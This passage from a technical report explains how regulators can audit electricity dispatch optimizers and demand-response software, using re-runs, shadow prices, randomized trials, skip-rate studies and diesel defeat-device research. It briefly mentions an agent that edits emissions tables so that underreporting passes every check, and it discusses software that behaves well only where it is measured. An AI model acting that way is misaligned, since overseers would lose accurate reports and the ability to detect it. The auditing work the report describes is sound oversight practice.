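A utility often doesn't know who in a household is elderly, disabled or poor, and many customers wouldn't want it to. Public agencies have gaps in their data too. The California Public Utilities Commission could not count solar and battery installations on tribal land because its data did not identify which ones were there.

A dispatch optimizer can often account for pollution damage and power cuts using data for each area, without household records. California already scores every neighborhood. The California Air Resources Board's *Cap-and-Invest dollars deliver cleaner air with community partnerships* describes a $27 million project to measure air quality block by block in more than 60 communities.

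The boundaries of disadvantaged areas need checking because they can change the result. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng counted a whole zip code as disadvantaged if any part of it qualified, so the group could include well-off streets.

Location is a poor guide to who is harmed by heat and high bills, because a wealthy suburb's average doesn't show what happens to a disabled person living there. A trial can instead ask participants about themselves and publish results only for groups, as in the pilot that White and Sintov used. An aggregator could also offer every customer a maximum indoor temperature that the software may never exceed, without asking about their health. This would protect people without identifying them, but it wouldn't show a regulator whether one group still bears most of the discomfort.

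### Objection: taxes and rebates should handle fairness

Many economists would let the optimizer find the lowest total cost and then compensate the losers from the savings. In the example, each hour the carbon price saves the valley $4,000 in health damage and costs the district $1,600, so the valley could compensate the district in full and still be better off. On this view, fairness terms in the dispatch raise the total cost, which is worse for everybody.

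The argument is strongest for bills, because a payment can offset a higher bill. Boyce and colleagues calculate that if the United States charged $50 a tonne for carbon and returned all the revenue in equal payments, the poorest 60% of households would come out ahead. For cost shifts between customers with and without solar panels, a rebate is simpler than adding a term to every battery controller's objective.

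The case for compensating people with money is weaker when the harm is to their health. Boyce and colleagues support such payments but say that money can't replace a healthy environment. Auction revenue can also pay for cleaner air. OEHHA, California's environmental health agency, estimates that 77% of the fine-particle reductions from projects funded by the carbon market occur among the state's priority populations. But these reductions may come from different sources and reach different streets than the pollution that dispatch moved, so they don't necessarily compensate the people harmed.

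Compensation also needs political support. Roedner Sutter and Fowlie estimate that selling the allowances California gives to industry would raise over $1 billion a year. The state gives them away to keep factories from moving elsewhere. In CEJA's *Environmental justice leaders stand with California lawmakers* (2026), a campaigner calls a proposal for more free allowances "yet another multibillion-dollar subsidy" for refiners.

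Regulators could reasonably use rebates to address higher bills, but write protections against dangerous heat, local pollution and long outages into the rules the software must follow. A rebate paid a month after a heatwave doesn't protect anyone during it. If a regulator chooses compensation for one of those harms instead, it should specify the payer, the amount and the date before the optimizer starts running.

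## Auditing the optimizer by inspecting and re-running it

A limit on indoor heat or local pollution protects people only if the software includes it and the control room follows the result. An auditor can check both with four records of each run: the inputs (offers, plant limits, demand and emissions rates), the formula with its weights and penalties, the solver's answer, and the instructions staff sent. These records are enough for the first four tests below, and the last test can be run without the formula.

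| Test | What goes in | What comes out | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the formulation | Code, weights and penalties | A list of terms and their values | The software contains the mandate |
| Check the shadow prices | One logged dispatch and its shadow prices | The most that any other dispatch could improve on it | The dispatch is the best one for the stated formula |
| Remove the emissions term | Logged inputs and a copy of the solver | A second dispatch | How much the term changed |
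| Sweep the weight | Logged inputs and a copy of the solver | The trade-off curve | Which weight the dispatch reflects |
| Infer the weights | Past inputs and decisions, without the code | A range of weights | Which weights the record rules out |

### Reading the formulation

Reading the code is the easiest test, and it catches a mandate that nobody implemented. The auditor has to check the size of the emissions term as well as its presence, because a small error can disable it. Suppose an engineer enters the $30 carbon price as $0.03, its value per kilogram, while the emissions rates are in tonnes. In the two-plant example, coal's cost then rises by three cents per megawatt-hour instead of $30, and coal still runs first. The same thing can happen if the coal plant's emissions rate is missing and the software treats the blank as zero, because coal then carries no carbon cost.

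The auditor should also compare each penalty with the cost of complying, to catch limits that never bind, like the earlier soft cap with a penalty of $20 a tonne.

US market operators already have to disclose some of these numbers. Electric Energy Online describes a FERC rule that makes each operator file its penalties for overloaded power lines, when those penalties can set prices, and the process for changing them. A regulator could require the same for an emissions weight.

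An auditor who reads the file they received learns only what is in that file. The operator may have run a different version on the day in question, and a term in the objective may have had no effect even if it was the right size.

### Checking a dispatch from its shadow prices

An auditor can verify that a dispatch is the best one without solving the problem again. The solver's shadow prices give a floor that no allowed dispatch can beat:

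floor = π × D − Σ μᵢPᵢ

Here π is the shadow price of demand D, and μᵢ is the shadow price of plant i's capacity Pᵢ. The floor is valid if, for every plant, μᵢ is not negative and π − μᵢ is no more than the cost per megawatt-hour the optimizer counts for that plant. Each megawatt-hour from plant i then costs at least π − μᵢ, and the plant can produce no more than Pᵢ, so the total cost cannot fall below the floor.

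With a carbon price of $30 a tonne, coal counts as $55 and gas as $52. The logged dispatch is 300 MW of coal and 400 MW of gas, which scores $37,300. The shadow prices are $55 for demand, $3 for gas capacity and zero for coal capacity, so the floor is 55 × 700 − 3 × 400, or $37,300. The score equals the floor, so no other dispatch can score lower. If the logged dispatch had been 500 MW of coal and 200 MW of gas, the score would have been $37,900. The auditor would know from the $600 gap that either this dispatch did not come from the stated formula or the control room changed it.

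The check takes a few multiplications per plant and per power line, so an auditor could apply it to all of the roughly 105,000 five-minute runs in a year. The auditor also doesn't have to trust the solver, because any valid set of prices gives a valid floor.

On/off decisions weaken the test. In the earlier example with two gas units and a $600 start-up cost, the best dispatch under a 500 t cap costs $23,100, but shadow prices can only prove that no dispatch under that cap costs less than $22,900. This $200 gap is normal. Solvers for such problems usually report the gap they stopped at, which the auditor can compare with the operator's stated tolerance.

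### Removing the emissions term

The auditor tests whether the mandate has any effect by deleting the emissions term, keeping every other input as logged, and solving again. The reference run in western markets is similar but removes exports to California instead of a carbon price.

| Logged hour | Emissions with the term | Emissions without it | Effect of the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon price of $20/t | 580 t | 580 t | None |
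| Carbon price of $30/t | 460 t | 580 t | −120 t |
| Carbon price of $30/t, coal plant limited to 300 MW by a fault | 460 t | 460 t | None |

At $20 a tonne, the mandate is included but has no effect. The last row shows that the operator described at the start, which reports 460 t and credits its legal duty, would have reported the same figure without that duty. The re-run keeps the fault in the inputs, so plain cost minimization also gives 460 t.

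A term that doesn't change the dispatch isn't necessarily defective, since the cheapest dispatch may already comply with a cap. A single hour is also weak evidence, so the useful result is the share of hours in a year in which the term changed the dispatch, along with the tonnes avoided and the extra cost.

In the Netherlands, a shortage of grid capacity delays new connections. Kryeziu, Zhu and Ursavas (2026), in *From Product Evidence to Access Rights*, modelled contracts that let a customer connect sooner by accepting restrictions for up to 15% of the year. Their system graded the evidence behind each proposed calendar of restricted hours, then allocated capacity. Applicants whose calendar failed could get a fallback contract with a flat reduction in capacity. Allowing this fallback raised the awarded capacity from 2.1 to 6.4 GW. When the researchers ignored the grades and offered the fallback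 to every eligible applicant, the model accepted the same 31 applicants in the same years, and the objective changed by less than €1.

The re-run holds other people's behavior fixed. Without a carbon price, the gas plant's owner might have offered a different price or closed the plant years ago. The test measures the term's effect on one dispatch, not the policy's effect on the grid. It is also harder to run on a learned controller, because the auditor would have to train a second one with an emissions weight of zero, and repeat the training several times because each run gives a slightly different controller.

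Replaying every hour can take too long for a large model, but Birbil and Chi showed that random sampling is a poor way to find rare breaches of a cap. If the software breaks the cap in one run out of 1,000, an auditor who replays 1,000 random runs has a 37% chance of seeing no breach. It makes sense to start with the hours in which a breach is most likely, such as evenings with little spare reserve.

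### Sweeping the weight

An auditor can trace the trade-off curve by solving the same hour at many carbon prices, then check where the real dispatch lies on it. The five-plant grid in Birbil and Chi's example, with 500 MW of demand, gives a fuller curve than a two-plant grid does.

| Carbon price ($/t) | Emissions | Cost, excluding carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Below 16.70 | 409 t | $12,100 |
| 16.70 to 25.00 | 367 t | $12,800 |
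| 25.00 to 27.80 | 335 t | $13,600 |
| 27.80 to 30.00 | 263 t | $15,600 |
| 30.00 to 40.00 | 191 t | $17,760 |
| Above 40.00 | 185 t | $18,000 |

Suppose the log records 367 t at a cost of $12,800. That dispatch is on the curve and reflects a carbon price between $16.70 and $25. If the operator had announced a price of $35, the auditor would have found that the announced price didn't match the one used.

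Suppose the log shows 350 t at $13,800. In the auditor's copy of the model, the cheapest way to reach 350 t costs $13,225, which is $575 less. The operator may have wasted that money, or the auditor's copy may lack a reserve requirement or line limit that applied that day. The auditor has to add the logged limits and redraw the curve before calling the difference waste.

The sweep also shows where a small change in the weight matters. Raising the price from $27 to $31 a tonne cuts emissions by 144 t, while doubling it from $40.50 to $81 changes nothing. A regulator reviewing the operator's choice of weight should look hardest at the range where emissions change most sharply.

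### Inferring the weights from past decisions

If the operator withholds the code, an auditor can use inverse optimization to look for the objective that would have produced the optimizer's decisions. *Inverse Optimization* (2021) lists power systems among the method's applications, and *Data-Driven Inverse Optimization for Marginal Offer Price Recovery in Electricity Markets* (2023) uses it to recover generators' offer prices.

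The condition, as set out in *Bayesian Inference for Estimating Generation Costs in Electricity Markets* (2026), is in this report's notation:

Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − oᵢ) ≥ 0 for every allowed dispatch p

Here oᵢ is the observed output of plant i, and wᵢ is the unknown weight the optimizer gives each megawatt-hour from that plant. In words, no allowed dispatch scores better than the one the operator chose. The usual procedure is to guess the weights, solve for the best dispatch under them and check whether it scores better than the observed one. If it does, the next step is to revise the weights and solve again, until the observed dispatch is optimal or close to it.

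Suppose an auditor knows the plants' prices and emissions rates in the two-plant example and sees three hours with different gas prices. The auditor can use each hour to rule out some weights.

| Gas price | Observed emissions | Carbon price that would explain it |
|---|---|---|
| $40/MWh | 460 t | At least $25/t |
| $42/MWh | 460 t | At least $28.30/t |
| $52/MWh | 580 t | At most $45/t |

Any carbon price from $28.30 to $45 fits all three hours. More hours would narrow this range only if their break-even prices fall inside it.

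The carbon price isn't the only explanation either. An optimizer that charged for local air pollution instead of carbon, at $20/MWh for coal and $2/MWh for gas, would have made the same three choices. An optimizer that only minimized cost would also have made them if a fault had limited the coal plant to 300 MW in the first two hours. The inverse method tested in *Bayesian Inference for Estimating Generation Costs in Electricity Markets* leaves out random outages, so it could mistake a fault for a preference. Setting all the weights to zero fits any record, because every dispatch then scores the same, and doubling all the weights doesn't change the optimizer's choices. Analysts avoid both problems by fixing one weight, for example by setting the weight on fuel cost to one.

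Inference is therefore poor evidence that an operator pursues a mandate, but it can disprove an operator's claim about the price it applies. At $80 a tonne, gas would have run before coal in the third hour. If the auditor can rule out a reserve or line limit that forced the coal plant to run, the operator did not apply that price in that hour.

### The best dispatch in hindsight

Operators have long used re-runs to evaluate their own performance, although on cost rather than emissions. PJM's Perfect Dispatch program simulates the real-time market once the actual demand and state of the plants are known. In *Perfect Dispatch*, Gisin, Gu and colleagues credited the program with more than $100 million in production cost savings in the first nine months of 2009.

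Some of the gap between the real and the perfect dispatch is the cost of precaution, not error. In the earlier reserve example, the operator spent $750 to hold back 50 MW of coal in case a plant failed. If nothing failed, the perfect dispatch skips that precaution and costs $750 less. Chen and Bresler (2010), in *Practices on real-time market operation evaluation*, therefore treat PJM's evaluation as a balance between operating risk and economic efficiency. They also use uplift as an indicator, which is the money paid to plants whose market income doesn't cover the cost of running as instructed.

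A benchmark that minimizes only cost can make compliance with a mandate look inefficient. In the two-plant hour, an operator who follows a carbon price of $30 a tonne spends $3,000 more than the cheapest dispatch would cost. The benchmark has to include the same emissions term as the live software, and the operator should publish the gap from the hindsight benchmark in tonnes as well as dollars.

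### Skipped units in the British control room

Britain measures how often control room engineers accept a more expensive option when a cheaper one was available, which is called a skip. In the last hour before delivery, companies tell the National Energy System Operator (NESO) what they would charge to raise their output (an offer) or what they would pay or charge to lower it (a bid). The engineers accept the ones they need.

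Owners of large batteries complained in an open letter that engineers skipped them about 80% of the time. NESO's predecessor hired the consultancy LCP Delta to measure the problem. LCP Delta's *BM Skip Rates Phase 2 Report* (2024) rebuilds the cheapest set of options that would have met the need in each five-minute period, then calculates the share of that set that engineers did not use. For example, the cheapest way to meet a need of 100 MWh might be 60 MWh from a battery at £90 per MWh and 40 MWh from a gas engine at £100 per MWh. If engineers take only 20 MWh from the battery and buy the missing 40 MWh from a larger plant at £120 per MWh, the skip rate is 40% and the skip adds £1,200 to the cost.

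Some cheaper options were not really available, so the method removes them in stages. NESO's *Skip Rate Methodology & Implementation guide* (2024) excludes offers from wind farms, units that would have worsened an overloaded part of the grid, actions that engineers took for network reasons, actions that would reverse an earlier instruction, and units that need more than about half an hour's notice. For offers from all technologies in the first seven months of 2024, the skip rate LCP Delta calculated fell from 71% with the fewest exclusions to 46% with all of them.

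The result therefore depends heavily on the reasons engineers record. LCP Delta lists codes such as system need, loss risk, response, unit commitment and "incomplete". In one of its examples, which uses an earlier version of the method, engineers skip three of six cheaper offers, a skip rate of 50%. Tagging the most expensive accepted offer as a network action lowers the rate to 33%, while tagging a cheap accepted offer instead raises it to 60%. An auditor should sample tagged actions and check whether the network problem existed at the time.

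Skip rates have fallen since 2023. LCP Delta found that engineers skipped 93% of in-merit battery offers in 2023 and 83% in early 2024, before the last exclusions. According to ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026), the battery rate averaged 49% in the first half of 2025 and 38% in the first half of 2026. Part of the drop after 2024 probably comes from the stricter exclusions. NESO set itself a target of 30% for all technologies from January to June 2026, and its *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026) reports 31%. In July the rate for all technologies rose to 39%. The battery rate that month was 44%, the same as a year earlier, although the volume of in-merit battery power had nearly tripled. Modo Energy, which sells battery market data, reports in *ME BESS GB* (2026) that by its own measure NESO took only 5% of in-merit battery offers in August.

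The percentages make the cost of skips look larger than it is. LCP Delta's *Materiality of skip rates* (2025) estimates it at £2.95 million a month from January to September 2025, a little over 1% of what NESO spends on balancing the grid. This is probably too high for the actions it covers, because the estimate assumes perfect foresight and treats each five-minute period separately, ignoring that batteries can run empty. But it excludes skips among the actions that relieve overloaded lines, which LCP Delta considers the most important omission.

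### Carbon in the British measures

Some companies asked NESO to include carbon in the skip target. Dyke (2026), NESO's director of system operations, declined in his reply, *Skip Rate Reduction Target*. He argued that NESO chooses units on capability and economic factors, "where carbon should already be considered", and that it has separate measures for carbon-free operation. The argument is reasonable to the extent that the carbon price in plants' offers reflects the value that the law places on emissions. British law sets no such value, so nobody can check this.

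One of the separate measures compared emissions from companies' planned generation with emissions after NESO's instructions. NESO's *Monthly Incentives February 2026 Report* (2026) found that its actions added an average of 6.79 g of CO2 per kilowatt-hour that month, or about 200 t an hour on a grid producing 30 GW. The largest increase was 55 g, at 1:30 a.m. on 6 February, when strong winds overloaded parts of the network. NESO says that actions needed to keep the grid stable often raise emissions. The measure doesn't show whether a cleaner action was available.

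The July report, under NESO's new business plan, has six monthly metrics, and none covers carbon. NESO may still publish a carbon figure elsewhere, but the monthly performance report now tracks how far the control room departs from the cheapest choice but not from the cleanest. The skip method could fill this gap with little extra work. NESO already rebuilds the set of available units every five minutes, so it could add each unit's emissions rate and publish the tonnes of emissions that a different choice would have avoided and the extra cost.

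### Human overrides

Even if an optimizer passes every test, people can change its answer afterward. Suppose the software applies a carbon price of $30 a tonne and returns 300 MW of coal and 400 MW of gas. An engineer moves 100 MW from gas to coal, citing reserve, and emissions rise from 460 t to 520 t. The auditor can check this by adding the reserve requirement to the model as a constraint and solving again. If the grid needed 100 MW of reserve on the gas plant, the re-run also gives 520 t, so the requirement explains the whole increase. If it needed only 50 MW, the re-run gives 490 t, and the engineer has to account for the other 30 t.

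This requires a log of the software's recommendation, the instruction sent, the time and a specific reason. US operators already have to publish part of this under a FERC rule described by Electric Energy Online, which covers the size, location, time and reason when staff start a plant outside the market. An early list of reason codes from Ontario's grid operator, IESO, separates security limits and reserve from data failures and input errors, so a reader can tell an engineer's judgment from bad data.

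Individual judgment may matter less than the way control rooms organize their work. NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes* tested 25 explanations for skips and found only a weak link with individual engineers' decisions, though the analysis had clear limits. The link was somewhat stronger for people with few shifts in the data. Zoning was a much stronger factor. Engineers divide units into zones and give each zone a share of the need, so an expensive unit in one zone can run while a cheaper one in another stands idle. The largest effects came from how skips were measured. For example, units that hold back power to stabilize the grid's frequency were counted as skipped, which NESO has since corrected.

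Some skips also save money over the day. NESO's *Skip rates* describes how engineers pay batteries near overloaded lines to stop exporting, and the batteries then sell the same energy again in the next period. Engineers sometimes pass over such a battery because using it would cost more overall, and the five-minute measure counts this as a skip. In October 2026 NESO opened a consultation on options that include using generators before these batteries. A written rule like this would be easier to audit than engineers' habits, because the auditor could add it to the model as a constraint.

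### Tests built from the operator's own numbers

All five tests can pass even when the input data are wrong. If the coal plant's emissions rate is recorded as 0.8 t/MWh instead of 1.0, as in the earlier example of an agent that edits the table, the operator underreports emissions. At a carbon price of $30 a tonne, the error also makes coal appear cheaper than gas, at $49 against $52. Yet the shadow prices match, the re-runs reproduce the log exactly, and the software applies its formula correctly.

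In their Dutch audit, Kryeziu and colleagues built each calendar of restricted hours from two public series, the electricity price and the demand left over after wind and solar. They then checked whether the calendar captured at least 80% of the best possible score on those same two series. They state that this tests compliance with the declared requirements and does not independently validate those requirements.

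They therefore kept other data out of the design, including the 2025 records of GOPACS, the platform Dutch grid operators use to manage overloaded lines. The 15% of hours ranked highest by leftover demand alone were 2.3 times as likely as an average hour to have GOPACS activity. For the chosen design, which also used prices, the figure was 1.4. A calendar could therefore pass the audit and still match real congestion less closely than a simpler one.

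For an emissions mandate, the outside data would be readings from monitors in power plants' chimneys, fuel purchases, or marginal rates from a model that the operator didn't build. The auditor also has to choose the criterion for a violation. Birbil and Chi point out that a regulator or an affected group may set this criterion after the system is running, and that it may depend on personal characteristics the optimizer cannot legally use. For example, an auditor can check whether demand-response events fall mostly on disabled customers even if the aggregator's software is not allowed to use data on who is disabled.

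### Access, records and independence

Outsiders can repeat only part of this work. NESO publishes its skip data daily but withholds the flows and limits on overloaded parts of the grid, citing their sensitivity and the rules against market abuse. The method uses those figures to exclude units, so a battery owner can't verify the exclusion that matters most to it. Kryeziu and colleagues also warn that outsiders cannot reproduce an operator's own connection study from public data. The practical answer is an auditor who sees everything under a duty of confidentiality and publishes the results, much as CAISO's market monitor does.

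An audit by an outside firm isn't necessarily independent. LCP Delta recalculated NESO's skip costs without seeing its results and matched them exactly. However, it accepted NESO's prices, volumes and classifications as correct because checking them was outside its contract. The match therefore shows that the arithmetic is right, but not that NESO classed the right units as unavailable, which is the doubtful part. LCP Delta had also designed the original method, and NESO paid for both jobs. LCP Delta still criticized the missing network actions, but a regulator would get a stronger test by choosing the auditor and the scope itself.

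Auditors need version records because models and data change. According to NESO's *Skip Rate* (2026), NESO reissued all its skip datasets in May 2025 and again in November to correct errors, including in the treatment of units needing long notice. Two auditors who downloaded data for the same month at different times could therefore calculate different rates without either making a mistake. NESO also can't apply its method to dates before December 2024, because it hadn't stored some of the data. To replay an hour, an auditor needs the inputs as they stood at the time, the code version, the penalties and the solver settings, and the operator has to save these before anyone asks for them.

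### What the EU AI Act adds

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires some of these records. The Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity. Developers of such systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and allow for human oversight. Birbil and Chi cite the Act's requirement of a conformity assessment as one reason to develop audit methods. For these systems, though, the developer can carry out the assessment itself, so outsiders may never see the model.

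Under the 2024 text, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, so an auditor relying on them has to check which date applies to the system.

Many dispatch optimizers may also fall outside this category. The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that protect equipment or people but that the infrastructure can function without, and a grid cannot function without dispatch. A conventional solver may not count as AI. A learned system that detects dangerous faults on power lines is more likely to qualify.

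Where the Act does apply, its risk assessment covers health, safety and fundamental rights, but the Act doesn't require a test of whether an optimizer is designed to reduce emissions. Software with no carbon term that always ran coal first could meet every requirement of the Act. A regulator who wants evidence about a mandated objective therefore has to ask for it through energy law or the operator's license, for example by requiring the operator to keep a runnable copy of each version and publish a yearly re-run without the emissions term.

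## Auditing results: comparison groups and tests outside the test

An auditor who can't see the software, or doesn't trust its input data, has to judge it by its results. A low emissions figure has at least four possible explanations. The software may be optimizing for low emissions. The cheapest choice may have happened to be the cleanest. The software may have shifted emissions to a place or an hour that the figure doesn't cover. Or it may keep emissions low only where someone measures them.

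### Observations that separate the explanations

Suppose an aggregator that charges electric cars reports low emissions for a month. In the earlier example of a grid with wind at night, night power is cheaper than day power ($25/MWh against $40/MWh) but has a higher marginal emissions rate (1.0 t/MWh against 0.4 t/MWh). Adding a carbon price of $30 a tonne brings the effective price to $55/MWh at night and $52/MWh by day, so a controller that includes the carbon price charges by day and pays $15/MWh more for electricity. A controller that minimizes only the electricity cost charges at night.

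If the month was so windy that wind farms had spare power every night, both controllers would charge at night and report almost no emissions, so the auditor has to look at hours in which the cheap power is also the dirty power. Even then, a controller with a fixed rule to charge at midday would pay the extra $15 without using any emissions data. To rule this out, the auditor can change the emissions signal and leave the prices alone. If a few test cars receive a daytime rate of 0.6 t/MWh instead of 0.4, day power counts as $58, and a controller that uses the signal switches to charging at night, while one with the fixed rule keeps charging at midday.

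| Explanation | When cheap power is dirty | When only the signal changes | Emissions outside the reported hours and places, compared with no mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pursues the aim | Pays more for cleaner power | Charging moves | Lower |
| Low cost happened to be clean | Buys the cheap power | Nothing moves | The same |
| It moved the harm | Pays more in reported hours | Charging moves | Higher |
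| It behaves well only where measured | Pays more in reported hours | Charging moves in reported hours | The same |

The last column matters most when the system passes the other two tests. If the report covers only weekdays, an aggregator that postpones weekday charging to a coal-heavy Sunday night raises Sunday's emissions above what they would have been without the mandate, whereas one that just ignores the carbon price on Sundays leaves them at that level.

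The conflict also has to be one where avoiding a tonne of emissions costs no more than the promised carbon price. A system that doesn't spend $200 to avoid a tonne may be applying its $30 price correctly. If cost and emissions never conflicted during the month, the auditor can't conclude that the system pursues the aim, however low the figure is.

### Randomized event days

Each entry in that last column needs a counterfactual, and the most reliable way to get one is to decide by lot when or where the system acts. For demand response, the auditor can randomize the days:

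1. Before the summer, write down which days qualify for an event, such as those with a forecast high above 32 °C.
2. On each qualifying day, let a coin toss decide whether the event takes place.
3. Compare average consumption on the two sets of days, including the hours after the event.

The table gives invented results for an average home. The marginal emissions rate is 0.35 kg/kWh during the event and 0.45 afterwards.

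| | Days without an event | Event days | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use from 5 to 8 p.m. | 6.0 kWh | 4.6 kWh | −1.4 kWh |
| Use from 8 p.m. to midnight | 5.2 kWh | 6.0 kWh | +0.8 kWh |
| Emissions, both periods | 4.44 kg | 4.31 kg | −0.13 kg |

An auditor who stopped measuring at 8 p.m. would credit the program with 0.49 kg, almost four times the real saving.

The estimates are uncertain because use varies from day to day. If average use in each period varies by about 0.5 kWh between hot days, ten days of each kind give a standard error of 0.22 kWh for each difference. The 1.4 kWh cut is much larger than its standard error. But the standard error of the emissions result is about 0.13 kg, as large as the result itself, so we cannot tell from this trial whether emissions fell.

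### Held-out customers

Randomly leaving some customers out of each event removes the effect of weather from the comparison, because both groups have the same weather. Suppose the aggregator has 10,000 homes, holds out 1,000 and calls the other 9,000. If use has a standard deviation of 2 kWh between homes in each period, the standard error of the difference in average use between the groups in each period is 2 × √(1/1,000 + 1/9,000), or 0.07 kWh. The standard error of the emissions result is about 0.04 kg, so one evening is enough to distinguish a saving of 0.13 kg from zero. Holding out these homes gives up a tenth of the possible cut in demand.

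The held-out homes have to come from enrolled customers, because people who volunteer for a program probably differ from those who don't in equipment and attitudes. The auditor also has to count every home the aggregator called, including those that refused. *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments*, a 2025 paper, cites a 2017 finding that up to 30% of households in direct-control programs override the thermostat during events. If 30% of the called homes override and save nothing, and the rest save 2 kWh each, the program saves an average of 1.4 kWh per called home. An aggregator that dropped the overriders from its data would report 2 kWh.

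The same method can test a mandate rather than a device. A randomly chosen half of the batteries in a fleet would receive the real emissions signal, and the other half would receive a constant one. Any difference between the halves would come from the signal. California's battery evaluations had no such comparison group for the 2019 rule.

### Estimated baselines and their errors

Most programs don't randomize anything. They pay customers for the gap between a baseline and their use during an event. The Canadian trial described earlier also paid this way, but its random event schedules let the researchers measure the effect without using the baseline formula.

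A baseline that averages recent days without events is too low when the operator calls events on the hottest days. If a home used 5.0 kWh on the milder days and would have used 6.0 on the event day, a true cut of 1.4 kWh appears as 0.4. Adjusting the baseline to the customer's use earlier on the event day corrects for the heat, but the adjusted baseline is too high if the house was cooled in advance.

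Random error adds another bias if the program pays for apparent cuts and charges nothing for apparent increases. When errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and customers do nothing at all, the average credited cut is:

σ ÷ √(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

With an error of 1 kWh per home, 10,000 homes would earn credit for about 4,000 kWh even if nobody responded to the event. An auditor can measure both problems by applying the formula to days without an event, when any saving it shows is an error.

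### A Swiss pilot

A recent Swiss pilot of three demand-response schemes for lowering peak load on local transformers shows how many things can complicate the comparison in practice. The *Dataset on residential electricity load profiles in Switzerland* (2026) includes data from 606 participant meters. In the pilot, 64 houses received a new device that switches water heaters and heat pumps individually, and 42 customers registered their cars for automatic charging control.

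The houses received the new devices between September and December 2023, as the heating season began, so comparing each house before and after would mix the device's effect with the weather's. Comparing houses that already had the device with those still waiting for it, on the same day, would avoid this, as long as the order of installation was unrelated to how much power each house used.

Enrollment was also a poor measure of participation. The first controlled charging session took place in June 2024, and the dataset has only 18 meters of customers with at least one such session. If it covers all 42 registered customers, fewer than half took part, and an average over the active cars would overstate the effect per registered customer by a factor of more than two. Participants never paid more than they would have under the standard tariff, so customers who can lose money may respond differently.

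*Residential Peak Load Reduction via Direct Load Control under Limited Information* (2026) describes what appears to be the direct-control part of the same pilot. Each day the central system collected 15-minute meter readings and the switching commands that the devices had carried out. An auditor would want both, because a command that a device didn't carry out can't have caused a drop in demand. Some of the cars were connected to a different transformer, and the researchers added their charging to the load of the one under study. For those cars, the effect on the studied transformer's peak was calculated and couldn't be confirmed by a meter there.

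### Diesel cars in the laboratory and on the road

Randomization doesn't help if a system behaves differently whenever someone measures it. Car regulators faced this problem with diesel engines. A new model had to keep its nitrogen oxide emissions under a limit while it followed a fixed speed profile on rollers in a laboratory.

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, measured the emissions of three diesel cars with portable instruments on five Californian routes that covered highways, cities and hills. Two of the cars also went through the official test at the state's laboratory. The US limit for nitrogen oxides was about 0.043 g/km.

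| Car | Laboratory | Road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not part of the laboratory tests | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the hilly route |

Car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. Car B also drove nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, and its emissions averaged six times the limit.

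The researchers checked for innocent explanations. No car showed a fault code. Cold engines usually emit more nitrogen oxides, but the road tests began with warm engines, which should have lowered the road figures. Driving conditions did matter, since all three cars emitted the most nitrogen oxides on hills and car B met the limit when it cruised at a steady 120 km/h on flat ground. But car C used the same type of exhaust treatment as car B and mostly stayed under the limit, so the technology could work on the road. Carbon monoxide was well below its limit on every route, so an auditor who measured only that gas would have passed all three cars.

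Three cars are too few to represent an industry, as Thompson and colleagues point out. The International Council on Clean Transportation, which had paid for their work, soon combined it with European data in ICCT (2014), which covers 15 diesel cars, 97 trips and more than 140 hours of driving.

### A formal definition of clean software

A gap between road and laboratory results doesn't prove that the software is at fault, because a steep hill is harder on an engine than a laboratory test. Computer scientists have tried to define how much difference is acceptable. *Is your software on dope?* (2017) proposed a hierarchy of definitions of clean software, and *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (Biewer, Baum and colleagues, 2023) turned two of them into a search method.

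Their definition of robust cleanness starts from a contract between the manufacturer and the user. The contract names the standard inputs, such as the official speed profile, and says how to measure the distance between two inputs and between two outputs. It also sets a threshold for each distance, κᵢₙ and κₒᵤₜ. For a program that always gives the same output for the same input, the condition is:

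if dᵢₙ(i[j], i′[j]) ≤ κᵢₙ at every moment j up to k, then dₒᵤₜ(o[k], o′[k]) ≤ κₒᵤₜ

Here i is a standard input with output o, and i′ is any other input with output o′. As long as a drive has stayed close to the official profile, its emissions must stay close to the official result.

Suppose the speed threshold is 10 km/h and the emissions threshold is 0.05 g/km. A car emits 0.02 g/km in the official test and 0.30 g/km on a drive that stays within 10 km/h of the test's speed profile. The difference of 0.28 g/km exceeds the emissions threshold, so the car violates the contract. If the driver had gone 30 km/h faster than the profile, the contract would not restrict emissions from that point on.

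Real cars don't emit exactly the same amount twice, so the full definition works in both directions. Every result that is possible in the official test must have a close match on the nearby drive, and every result on the nearby drive must have a close match in the official test. Biewer and colleagues also use a more flexible version, func-cleanness, which replaces the two thresholds with a function f:

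dₒᵤₜ ≤ f(dᵢₙ)

The allowed difference in emissions can then grow with the difference in driving, instead of the contract ending abruptly at 10 km/h.

The tester still has to find a drive that breaks the contract. Biewer and colleagues compute each drive's margin before a violation, then change the drive. The method always accepts a change that reduces the margin. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes accepts a change that increases the margin, with probability exp(−β × increase), where the tester chooses β. With β at 50, it would accept an increase of 0.02 g/km 37% of the time. The search ends when the margin falls below zero.

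*Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) warns that doping tests are very hard to carry out in practice, partly because human drivers can't follow a speed profile exactly. *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (2020) accounts for this by allowing differences in timing as well as speed. Its tests of a real diesel car found increases in nitrogen oxides that physics was very unlikely to explain. The paper recommends leaving out any test drive on which physics could account for much higher emissions.

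A grid optimizer would need a different contract, because correct dispatch can change abruptly. In the two-plant example with a carbon price of $30 a tonne, gas runs first if it costs $42.90/MWh, and coal runs first if gas costs $43.10. That 20-cent increase raises emissions from 460 t to 580 t, so a simple threshold would flag correct software. The auditor can instead match each reported hour with an unreported one that has nearly the same demand, offers and outages, and discard pairs whose hours fall on opposite sides of a break-even price. If the remaining pairs show 460 t in reported hours and 580 t in unreported ones, the operator isn't applying the carbon price outside the report.

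### Purpose or effect

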